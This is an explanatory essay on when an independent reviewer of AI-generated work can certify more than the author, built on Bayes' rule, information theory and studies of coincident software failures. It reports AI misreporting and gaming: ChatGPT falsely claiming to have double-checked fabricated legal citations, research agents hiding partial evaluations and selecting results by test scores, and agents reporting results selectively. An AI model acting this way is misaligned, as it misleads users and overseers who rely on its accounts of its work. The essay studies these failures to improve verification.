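# Independent review of AI-generated work: when a reviewer can certify more than the author, and how to test it

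## What a reviewer's verdict tells you

In an independent review, someone other than the author decides whether the work is right. Courts, scientific journals, auditors and software teams use some form of it. AI models now write code, legal briefs and research reports faster than people can read them, so AI models also do some of the checking, and sometimes the model that did the work also checks it. A review is useful only if its verdict would have been different had the work been wrong.

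The lawsuit Mata v. Avianca includes a well-documented example of a check that failed this condition. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury, used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case. The brief his firm filed on 1 March 2023 cited court decisions that did not exist. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, it replied that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to screenshots transcribed in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023). When Schwartz asked about the other cases, ChatGPT said they were real too. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT had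 no way to double-check anything.

It is unclear when this exchange took place. Schwartz first implied that he had asked before at least one of the filings, and later swore that he had asked only after Judge P. Kevin Castel threatened sanctions. Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory" in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. The date mattered for the finding of bad faith, but ChatGPT's answer was equally weak evidence on either date.

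LoDuca, who signed the brief, read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but opened none of the cited cases. Avianca's lawyers looked the citations up and listed seven decisions that they could not find. The court searched and could not find them either, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. If the cases had been real, ChatGPT would almost certainly have given the same answer, and LoDuca would still have signed, but the database searches would have found the cases.

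### Author, reviewer and specification

The *author* is the model, person or system that produced the work under review. A *reviewer* is a model, a person or a program, such as a test suite, that judges the finished work. The *verdict* is to accept or reject the work, although many reviewers also return comments or a score. ChatGPT was the author of the fake citations, and it also became their reviewer when Schwartz asked it whether they were real.

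A reviewer checks the work against a *specification*, the statement of what the work is supposed to do or show. An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing which specification the reviewer used. LoDuca in effect checked whether the brief read well, a standard it may well have met, while Avianca's lawyers checked whether the cited cases existed and supported the argument.

*Models should verify each other*, a set of slides from the University of Texas computer science department, gives a software example of the same roles. A cache (a store of saved results) leaks one customer's entries to another, and the specification is that customers must not see each other's entries. A coding agent edits the file, adds a test, runs the tests and reports that the fix is correct. The agent wrote the fix, the test and the verdict. The slides recommend, as a strong default, that whoever builds a change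 should not also make the final judgement on it.

A reviewer has two error rates. The *false acceptance rate*, or miss rate, is the share of wrong work that the reviewer passes. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct work that it rejects. Research papers often write "false positive rate" instead, which can mean either one, depending on the task. In studies of models that grade answers, a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepted. In studies of tools that detect fake citations, it is a genuine citation that the tool flagged.

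### What an acceptance is worth

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply in odds. If 80% of an author's work is correct, the odds that a given piece is correct are 4 to 1. After an acceptance,

odds after = odds before × (share of correct work passed ÷ share of wrong work passed)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio* of an acceptance, which is the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct work divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong work. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives this rule for a chain of checks and describes the two extremes. A reviewer that never accepts wrong work has an infinite ratio, so its acceptance makes it certain that the work is correct. If the ratio is 1, the reviewer accepts correct and wrong work equally often, and its acceptance doesn't change how likely the work is to be correct.

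Suppose 800 of 1,000 pieces of work are correct and a reviewer passes 90% of the correct ones. The accepted work then includes 720 correct pieces, however many wrong ones the reviewer passes. If it passes 30% of the 200 wrong pieces, it accepts 60 of them, so 720 of the 780 accepted pieces are correct. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models checking their own answers about medical images passed an average of 71% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the reviewer would accept 142 wrong pieces. The last row of the table shows a reviewer that passes everything.

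| Share of wrong work passed | Correct pieces accepted | Wrong pieces accepted | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 720 | 60 | 3.0 | 92% |
| 71% | 720 | 142 | 1.27 | 84% |
| 100% (passes everything) | 800 | 200 | 1.0 | 80% |

Confidence starts at 80% in every row. The reviewer with the 71% miss rate still rejects some wrong work, but its approval raises confidence by less than four percentage points. For approval to raise confidence from 80% to 99%, a reviewer that passes 90% of correct work could pass at most about 3.6% of wrong work.

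The 30% row is close to how some model reviewers perform. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that one language model grading solutions to problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for an acceptance. If the author is right 80% of the time, the model's acceptance would raise confidence in a solution from 80% to about 91%.

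### Rejections, and work that is rarely wrong

Bayes' rule applies to rejections as well. In the example, the reviewer with the 30% miss rate rejects 140 wrong pieces and 80 correct ones, so a rejected piece still has a 36% chance of being correct. The reviewer with the 71% miss rate rejects the same 80 correct pieces but only 58 wrong ones, so most of the pieces it rejects are correct.

A reviewer can lower its false acceptance rate by being stricter, but it will then also reject more valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well 19 current models write programs that check the work of AI agents. These checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one class of tasks, the checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the attacks meant to fool them, but only 23% of the valid solutions. Acceptance by such a checker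 is strong evidence that a solution is valid, but the checker would reject 616 of the 800 correct pieces above. A team facing this many false alarms may well start to override it.

How much a rejection tells you also depends on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026) measured how well language models detect fabricated references in papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, which the study treats as a realistic rate for a publication venue, even the top-ranked model on this measure is right in only 16.3% of the cases it flags. Its flags are still informative, because each one multiplies the odds that a reference is fake by more than nine, but those odds started at 1 to 49. Such a flag justifies looking the reference up, and probably nothing harsher.

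Schwartz had a rejection and, in effect, dismissed it as a false alarm. He testified that he had searched for Varghese and could not find it, and that when Avianca's lawyers reported the same problem, he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. That might be reasonable for an obscure state ruling. But Varghese was cited by volume and page number in the Federal Reporter, the standard printed series of federal appeals decisions, and a search by volume and page very rarely misses a decision that exists. Castel found that the citation belonged to a different case.

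The author's record affects the result as much as the reviewer's rates. If the author is right half the time, an acceptance from the reviewer with the 30% miss rate raises confidence in the work from 50% to 75%. If the author is right 95% of the time, an acceptance from the same reviewer raises it from 95% to a little over 98%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines *verifier gain* as the share of accepted work that is correct minus the share of all the author's work that is correct. The gain here is 25 percentage points with the weaker author and about 3 with the stronger one.

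### Accuracy and independence

The arithmetic so far gives each reviewer a single false acceptance rate, but a reviewer may catch one author's mistakes and miss another's. Bayes' rule still applies if the formula uses the reviewer's false acceptance rate for this author's wrong work. People seldom have that rate. They have a benchmark score, measured on wrong answers from other models or people, and assume it applies to this author. Aksu states explicitly that the rule holds for a verifier whose errors are independent of the author's, given whether the work is correct.

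Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the errors in a broad test collection but 70% of one author's errors, because both tend to misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. If the other numbers from the example stay the same, the test collection suggests that an acceptance should raise confidence to 97%, but for this author it raises confidence only to 84%. A reviewer that misses 30% of every author's errors would score worse on the test collection, but its acceptance would raise confidence in this author's work to 92%.

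Independence is a property of an author and reviewer together, whereas accuracy describes a reviewer on some body of work. A reviewer is independent of an author to the extent that it misses that author's errors no more often than it misses comparable errors from elsewhere. This means nobody can certify a model as an independent reviewer in general, only as independent of a particular author. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently of the author. In this example, the ratio would be 7 if the test collection consisted of planted errors.

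Independence on its own is worth nothing, of course. A coin toss is perfectly independent of every author, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

It can be hard to tell a lenient reviewer from one that shares the author's mistakes, because both let wrong work through. Jin and colleagues separated the two by having each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that some models accept nearly anything and that some make errors that fool everyone. Each model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The models were small and the questions were about medical images, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. But the result shows that a reviewer's average miss rate can be the wrong number to use for a particular author.

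### How common self-review is

AI systems now review a good deal of the code they write. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events organiser for engineering managers. The survey had 377 participants, all engineers or engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

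The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has an obvious interest in the finding that companies review AI code badly. The 377 respondents can't represent the whole industry. The 47% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how much code is reviewed this way, or show whether the reviewing agent starts a new session or continues the one that wrote the code.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the product. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

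A larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), points in a similar direction, though it does not count self-review as such. It also has a link to a vendor, since three of its four authors work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells AI code review. The study surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company. Among those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Several interviewed developers described AI tools clearing up the low-level defects. Where AI tools do this, the AI reviewer may be the only one looking for an error in a particular line, so its miss rate on that author's errors matters a great deal. The paper also describes how widely practice varies. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans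 must not review the code, while guidelines from the Debian project require human review of every change.

Few organisations collect the figures needed to work out what their reviewers' approvals are worth. Only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations track defects that slip through to production, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics. Specifications are also rare. Only 14% reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

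## Why a reviewer can certify more than the author

An author's approval of its own work mostly repeats an earlier judgement, because the author has normally judged the work before delivering it. This weakens the case for having the author certify the work, even though it usually knows the work better than anyone else does.

### The author has already selected the work

Suppose an author writes 1,500 drafts, 1,000 correct and 500 wrong. It checks each draft and delivers only those that pass. The check passes 80% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, so the author delivers 800 correct pieces and 200 wrong ones, the same mix as in the previous section's example. The check has raised the share of correct work from 67% to 80%.

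Suppose a customer asks the author whether one of the delivered pieces is right. If the author repeats its earlier judgement, it approves all 1,000 pieces, and confidence stays at 80%. That 80% already includes the author's check, so a customer who used the author's error rates to multiply the odds by two (80% ÷ 40%) and arrived at 89% would be counting the check twice.

The author's second check can catch some errors that its first check missed by chance. Say that 400 of the 500 wrong drafts contain slips, which the author catches three times in four, and the other 100 rest on a misunderstanding, which it never catches. The first check passes 100 of each kind. The second catches 75 of the remaining slips and none of the misunderstandings, so it passes 125 of the 200 wrong drafts it sees, or 62.5%, up from 40% on the first check. The table compares this with a reviewer that has the same average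 error rates as the author but makes unrelated mistakes.

| Who checks the 1,000 delivered pieces | Correct pieces passed | Wrong pieces passed | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author, repeating its verdict | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The author, checking afresh | 640 | 125 | 84% |
| An independent reviewer, equally skilled | 640 | 80 | 89% |

Although the reviewer is no better at checking than the author, its approval is worth more, but only because the author has already removed most of the errors the author can see.

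*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves a general version of this for software. If a method misses some faults more often than others, the chance that a fault survives two rounds of it is higher than the square of the method's average miss rate. The difference equals the variance of the miss rate across faults.

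They illustrated the result with an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Some students read the code and others ran tests. In one program, a reader missed 44.0% of the faults on average. The researchers calculated that two readers together would miss 25.3%, compared with 19.4% if their misses were independent. A reader and a tester together would miss only 17.9%, even though a tester alone missed more than a reader, 49.3% on average. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. In the other program the mixed pair had a smaller advantage, missing 19.9% against 23.5% for two readers. The two readers are different people using the same method, so one person reading twice would presumably miss more than they would.

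The selection argument holds only if the author checked its work before delivering it. If it delivered a first draft unread, its later approval is its first judgement of the work and deserves full weight. That is probably rare with current models, many of which check their work while solving. The author may also have learned something since delivery, such as a test result, but then the customer can ask for that result.

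### What a verdict adds to the work

Information theory gives a more exact condition. Let T be the truth about the work (correct or not), A the work itself and V the verdict. The *conditional mutual information* I(T;V|A) is the average amount by which learning V reduces uncertainty about T for someone who already has A. The verdict adds information only if

I(T;V|A) > 0

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, builds an analysis of self-review on this quantity, under different letters.

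In many reviews the reviewer has nothing to go on except the work. It reads A and computes V, so the truth can affect the verdict only by way of the work. Such a sequence, T → A → V, is a *Markov chain*, and in a Markov chain I(T;V|A) is zero, as the *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) set out. The rest takes one line. There are two ways to split the information that A and V together hold about T:

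I(T;A) + I(T;V|A) = I(T;V) + I(T;A|V)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(T;V) can't exceed I(T;A). This is the *data processing inequality*. A verdict computed from the work alone can't contain more information about the truth than the work does.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a model asked what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model can write the same fluent answer whether or not the study exists, so a reviewer who sees only that answer can't tell whether the study is real. Adding reviewers doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on, because Mason and Anand prove that later judges in such a stack never see finer distinctions than earlier ones. The proof doesn't apply to a judge that goes back to the original work with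 a new source of evidence. For example, a database search exposed the fake Varghese ruling, which another careful reading of the brief would not have done.

A reviewer therefore needs something that is not in the work, such as other knowledge, a tool, a measurement or the original source. Data processing inequalities hold for systems that evolve without an external memory. In *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, Buscemi (2016) proved the converse, that a system for which these inequalities hold has no such memory. For a reviewer, a legal database or a laboratory instrument serves as the external memory.

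Knowledge that the author shares is worth less, because the author has already used it. Brilliant derives a limit for this case. Let Z stand for the blind spots that author and reviewer have in common. If the verdict carries no information about the truth beyond what the work and Z contain, then

I(T;V|A) ≤ I(T;Z|A)

The same ceiling holds for any number of verdicts from such reviewers. This result depends mostly on the assumption, which rules out from the start a reviewer that brings anything else. Still, it is a fair objection to a team that asks one model the same question ten times and counts ten approvals. Brilliant also concludes that many acceptances provide no more evidence than one, which doesn't follow from the bound. Repetition can average out chance slips, as it did when the author in the table checked afresh, but it can't correct the shared misunderstanding.

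### What a reviewer can add by reading alone

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on.

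Anyone who works through the mathematics can find a sign error of this sort. By the data processing inequality, a reviewer who reports it adds no information, because an ideal reader of the manuscript would already know about it. But a person with one day to read 722 manuscripts can't work through the mathematics in all of them, so the reviewer's report is still useful to that person.

The inequality ignores limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Unlike the standard measure, it can increase through processing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a different measure and reaches a similar conclusion, that computation alone can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

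The condition above is too strict for a busy person. A verdict is useful to them if it includes something they could not have worked out from the work in the time they had. A reviewer that only reads the work can meet this condition by reporting an arithmetic slip or a total that doesn't match its table. More reading time helps with finding such errors, but if someone copied a measurement wrongly from an instrument and the wrong value looks plausible, the reviewer needs the instrument's record to find the mistake.

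The author also has limited time, so the same allowance applies to it. An author that spent a minute on its first check may find more in an hour, so self-review can still be useful despite the selection argument. However, models have a poor record of correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback.

### When checking is easier than producing

Solving x³ − 7x + 6 = 0 takes some algebra, but checking the answer x = 2 takes one line: 8 − 14 + 6 = 0. The check is quicker and follows a different route, so a mistake in the algebra will not normally recur in it. Even the author's own check is good evidence here, provided the author does the substitution and shows it. For some specifications, though, the check covers only part of what was asked. If the task was to find every solution, x = 2 passes the substitution but the answer is incomplete, because 1 and −3 are also solutions.

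A second reader of a medical image looks at the same picture and answers the same question as the first, so a shadow that misled the first reader can mislead the second. This may partly explain why the models in the study by Jin and colleagues approved so many of their own wrong answers. An earlier scan or a biopsy result would help a reviewer more than another look at the same image.

Most work falls between these cases. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a good set of test cases, a reviewer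 doesn't have to trace code by hand. Proof checkers help the most, but only with work that an author can state formally.

A model reviewer doesn't necessarily take the easier route of checking a solution without producing its own. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. Each model then reviewed solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. The reviewers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake.

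The study's most important finding for choosing a reviewer is that stronger authors' errors are harder to detect. In mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak author, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the reviewer passed every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by about 3.1 for the weak author and 1.2 for the strong one. If each author were right 80% of the time, acceptance would raise confidence in a solution to 93% for the weak author but only 83% for the strong one.

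Zhou and colleagues traced this to the way strong models go wrong. A strong author may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. Weaker authors contradict themselves or make other visible errors, and a separate model that looked for such errors found fewer of them as authors improved. This fits the selection argument that an author that has removed its visible errors leaves the reviewer with the less visible ones, though the study did not test that argument.

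The example pairs a reviewer and an author from the same developer, Alibaba, so shared training may explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it because nearly every reviewer showed the same pattern across the three subject areas. The comparison also used only problems that every author had answered incorrectly at least once, so the drop does not simply reflect strong authors failing on harder problems. The models are far behind those of late 2026, and the exact percentages probably don't apply to newer models. But the trend also held for reasoning models and for the larger Qwen3-235B.

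A stronger reviewer only partly solved the problem. When the author was strong, review by either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the small Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Review helped weaker authors more. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before review and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A team that upgrades its author but keeps its reviewer should therefore measure the reviewer's miss rate again, because the old figure is probably too low.

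### What the author tried and discarded

In some respects the author has the advantage. Suppose an analyst runs four versions of a statistical test and reports the one with the best result. If there is no real effect and each version has a 5% chance of a false positive, four independent versions have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one. Versions that share data usually give correlated results, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. A reviewer who sees only the one well-executed test cannot know about the other three.

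The reported analysis may have nothing wrong with it. In experiments for *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already studied, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between estimates from teams with different ideologies. The paper concludes that the main problem is often selection among defensible analyses. A reviewer who approves such an analysis may be right that the method is defensible but miss how it was selected.

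Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this and related problems in two systems that carry out machine learning research from idea to finished paper. In one test, they flipped 30% of the test labels at random, so no method should have reliably scored above 70%. One run reported 71.0%. The code showed that the system had evaluated its method on only part of the data, which its paper did not mention. In another test, they swapped the test scores of five candidate experiments and left the training and validation scores alone. Both systems still favoured the experiments with high test scores, which means they were choosing what to report using results that were supposed to be an unbiased final check.

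Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the research for such flaws. With only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it classified 74% correctly. Under the condition above, the logs are information about T that is not in A, and here the author's side holds them. They are worth demanding, but an auditor that is wrong in about a quarter of cases is far from able to certify that no selection took place.

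Sometimes the author has lost the record too. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) warns that an AI assistant without memory between prompts doesn't flag earlier versions of an analysis and leaves no audit trail unless the analyst builds one. If such an assistant says it ran only one test, its statement is very weak evidence that it did.

The system that wrote the work may also have signals that don't appear in the text. Mason and Anand tested four small models on 200 questions, half of which had no correct answer, and assumed that a supervisor could verify 30% of the responses. Accuracy reached 90.2% when the supervisor chose responses by the model's internal uncertainty about each word, compared with 87.6% when the supervisor chose by length. The signal failed on citations because the models generated fake ones with less uncertainty than real ones.

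An outside reviewer can recover some of what is missing by repeating the analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes an *m-value*, the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same question would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes replaying the agent to detect selective reporting and correct the reported p-value. The correction is needed because agents behave unpredictably. They refused to select results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another.

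Even then, a reviewer can seldom establish why an author chose one version. In a case described in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI analysts examined several ways of constructing a published paper's sample, and only the one the paper used gave a result that was significant at the usual 5% level. That is consistent with selective reporting, but the researchers may have had good reasons they did not write down. *When AI Analysts Disagree* suggests that authors document the important alternatives they considered and briefly explain why they rejected them.

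## Calculating what shared errors cost

An author and its reviewer usually fail on many of the same tasks, so the share of work that is wrong and still passes review can be several times higher than the product of their separate error rates. For example, if the author gets 6.8% of its tasks wrong and the reviewer misses 17% of errors, multiplying the two figures gives about 1.2%. That result is valid only if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to where the author goes wrong.

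### The escape rate

The *escape rate* is the share of all the author's work that is wrong and passes review. Let b(x) be the author's chance of making an error on task x, and t(x) the reviewer's chance of missing an error on that task. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses these letters for the builder and the tester of a piece of software, but they fit any author and reviewer. Suppose for now that on any single task the reviewer's luck is unrelated to the author's. The chance that an error gets through on task x is then b(x) × t(x), and the escape rate is the average of this product over all the tasks that come up:

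escape rate = E[b × t]

Here E[ ] means the average over tasks. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so another way to write the same rate is

escape rate = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the simple multiplication, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive if the reviewer misses more errors on the tasks where the author makes more of them, and negative if the reviewer misses fewer on those tasks.

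Suppose 90% of tasks are easy. The author errs on 2% of these, and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors. The other 10% of tasks are hard. The author errs on half of these, and the reviewer misses 80% of those errors. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Author's errors | Share of these errors missed | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 10% | 18 |
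| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 680 | 61% | 418 |

Averaged over all tasks, the reviewer's miss rate is 17%. If those misses were independent of the author's errors, about 116 of the 680 errors would escape. Instead, 418 escape, because most of the author's errors are on the hard tasks, where the reviewer is weakest. Errors therefore escape on 4.2% of all tasks rather than 1.2%, and the difference of 3 percentage points is the covariance. If the reviewer passes 90% of correct work, one accepted piece in 21 is wrong, but a customer who assumed independence would expect one in 74.

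### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as the escape rate divided by the rate that independence predicts. The predicted rate is the author's error rate times the reviewer's miss rate on errors planted independently of the author. In the example, if the planted errors are spread evenly over the tasks, the ratio is 4.18% ÷ 1.16%, or about 3.6. Dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors (61%) by its miss rate on planted errors (17%) gives the same ratio, because the author's error rate cancels out. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer catches this author's errors more often than planted ones.

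The ratio can't rank reviewers by itself. The next table keeps the same author, with its 680 errors, and changes the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Misses on easy tasks | Misses on hard tasks | Misses on planted errors | Errors that escape | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 80% | 17% | 418 | 3.6 |
| Better on easy tasks | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 409 | 4.8 |
| Better on hard tasks | 10% | 60% | 15% | 318 | 3.1 |
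| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 340 | 1.0 |

The improved reviewer that is better on easy tasks stops only nine more of the author's errors than the original reviewer, while the other improved reviewer stops 100 more. A team that chose between the two by their miss rates on planted errors would pick the first, at 12.5% against 15%. The coin toss lets through fewer errors than the original reviewer, but it rejects half of the correct work.

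The ratio also has an upper limit of 1 divided by the reviewer's miss rate on planted errors, because a reviewer can miss at most 100% of the author's errors. The limit is 5.9 for the original reviewer and 2 for a reviewer that misses half of the planted errors, however many blind spots it shares with the author. Very large ratios are possible only where failures are rare, as they were in the experiments with programs described below.

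### Difficulty is enough

The excess in the example comes entirely from tasks that are hard for both the author and the reviewer. The two need not have anything in common, and could be people who trained in different countries and never met.

This result comes from work on *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides each output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separation would not be enough. They let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers chosen at random work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)², and over all inputs

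chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally difficult. Programs by separate teams therefore fail independently only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. One tail makes the 60% condition more likely, which raises the chance of a second. Similarly, an error by the author suggests that the task was hard, and the reviewer is more likely to miss an error on a hard task.

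The difference is small with coins, but it can be huge when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they assumed a distribution in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. They calculated that a designer who assumed independence would expect five versions to bring the whole system's failure rate below one in a billion, but would need seventeen. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, the two would fail together on 0.003% of inputs, less than a hundredth of that figure.

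An author and a reviewer do different jobs, so there are two difficulty functions instead of one, and a covariance replaces the variance. Ghanem points out that the covariance can't be negative if b and t both rise with the same underlying difficulty.

A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the reviewer shares the author's training. If someone planted errors in the same proportions as the author's own, 180 on easy tasks for every 500 on hard ones, the reviewer would miss 61% of those too, and the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 1. Anyone estimating the ratio with planted errors has to decide whether to match their difficulty to that of the author's errors.

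Shared training can add to the effect of difficulty. Ghanem argues that a model prone to writing a certain flawed pattern will also tend to judge that pattern correct when it reviews. The reviewer is then more likely to miss the author's particular error than another error on the same task, which breaks the assumption that the author's and reviewer's luck on a single task is unrelated. If the reviewer misses 95% of the author's own errors on hard tasks, compared with 80% of errors in general, 493 errors escape instead of 418, and the ratio rises from 3.6 to about 4.3. The ratio measured against planted errors of matching difficulty rises from 1 to about 1.2. In this example, a different reviewing model might prevent the extra 75 escapes, but the other 418 would remain unless the new model was also better at hard tasks.

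### How a different method can beat independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that work by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The covariance between these functions can then be negative, in which case the programs would in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

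Suppose the reviewer in the example switched to a method that missed 10% of errors on the hard tasks and 17.8% on the easy ones. Its miss rate on errors planted evenly across tasks would still be 17%, but 82 of the author's 680 errors would escape, compared with 418 before. Independence would give 116, so the ratio of actual to expected escapes would be 0.7. A check that is equally reliable on every task, such as substituting a solution back into an equation, brings the covariance to zero. The covariance becomes negative only if the check works best on the tasks where the author makes errors most often.

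The railway signalling experiment by Littlewood and colleagues offers some evidence that this can happen. In one of the two programs, a code reader and a tester together would miss about four percentage points fewer faults than if their misses were independent. In the other, they would miss half a point more, so the covariance there was slightly positive.

One type of fault accounts for part of the benefit. Four of the 16 planted faults involved labels that describe a train's route over sections of track. Readers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%. On the other 12 faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. The percentages are rough because there were so few faults of the first type, and the experiment compared two reviewers rather than an author and a reviewer. Still, this pattern produces negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues thought separately written programs were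 unlikely to do better than independence in practice, but found it more plausible that different ways of finding faults would.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

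Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that a common set would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Still, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Independent failures would be expected to produce 127 joint failures, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about this experiment and its recent replication. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations too high, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

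Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This caused joint failures on only eight tests, because the mistake affected different inputs in different programs. Other programmers handled only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Of two programs with that fault, one failed 231 tests and the other failed 37, all of which were among the 231. A shared misunderstanding can therefore lead to anything from almost no overlap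 in failures to complete overlap.

About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations. One is Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some parts of the problem are harder than others. Another is that compilers and testing catch the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the typical human misconceptions. That would be the selection effect again, but this time the remaining errors would be ones that outside reviewers also tend to miss.

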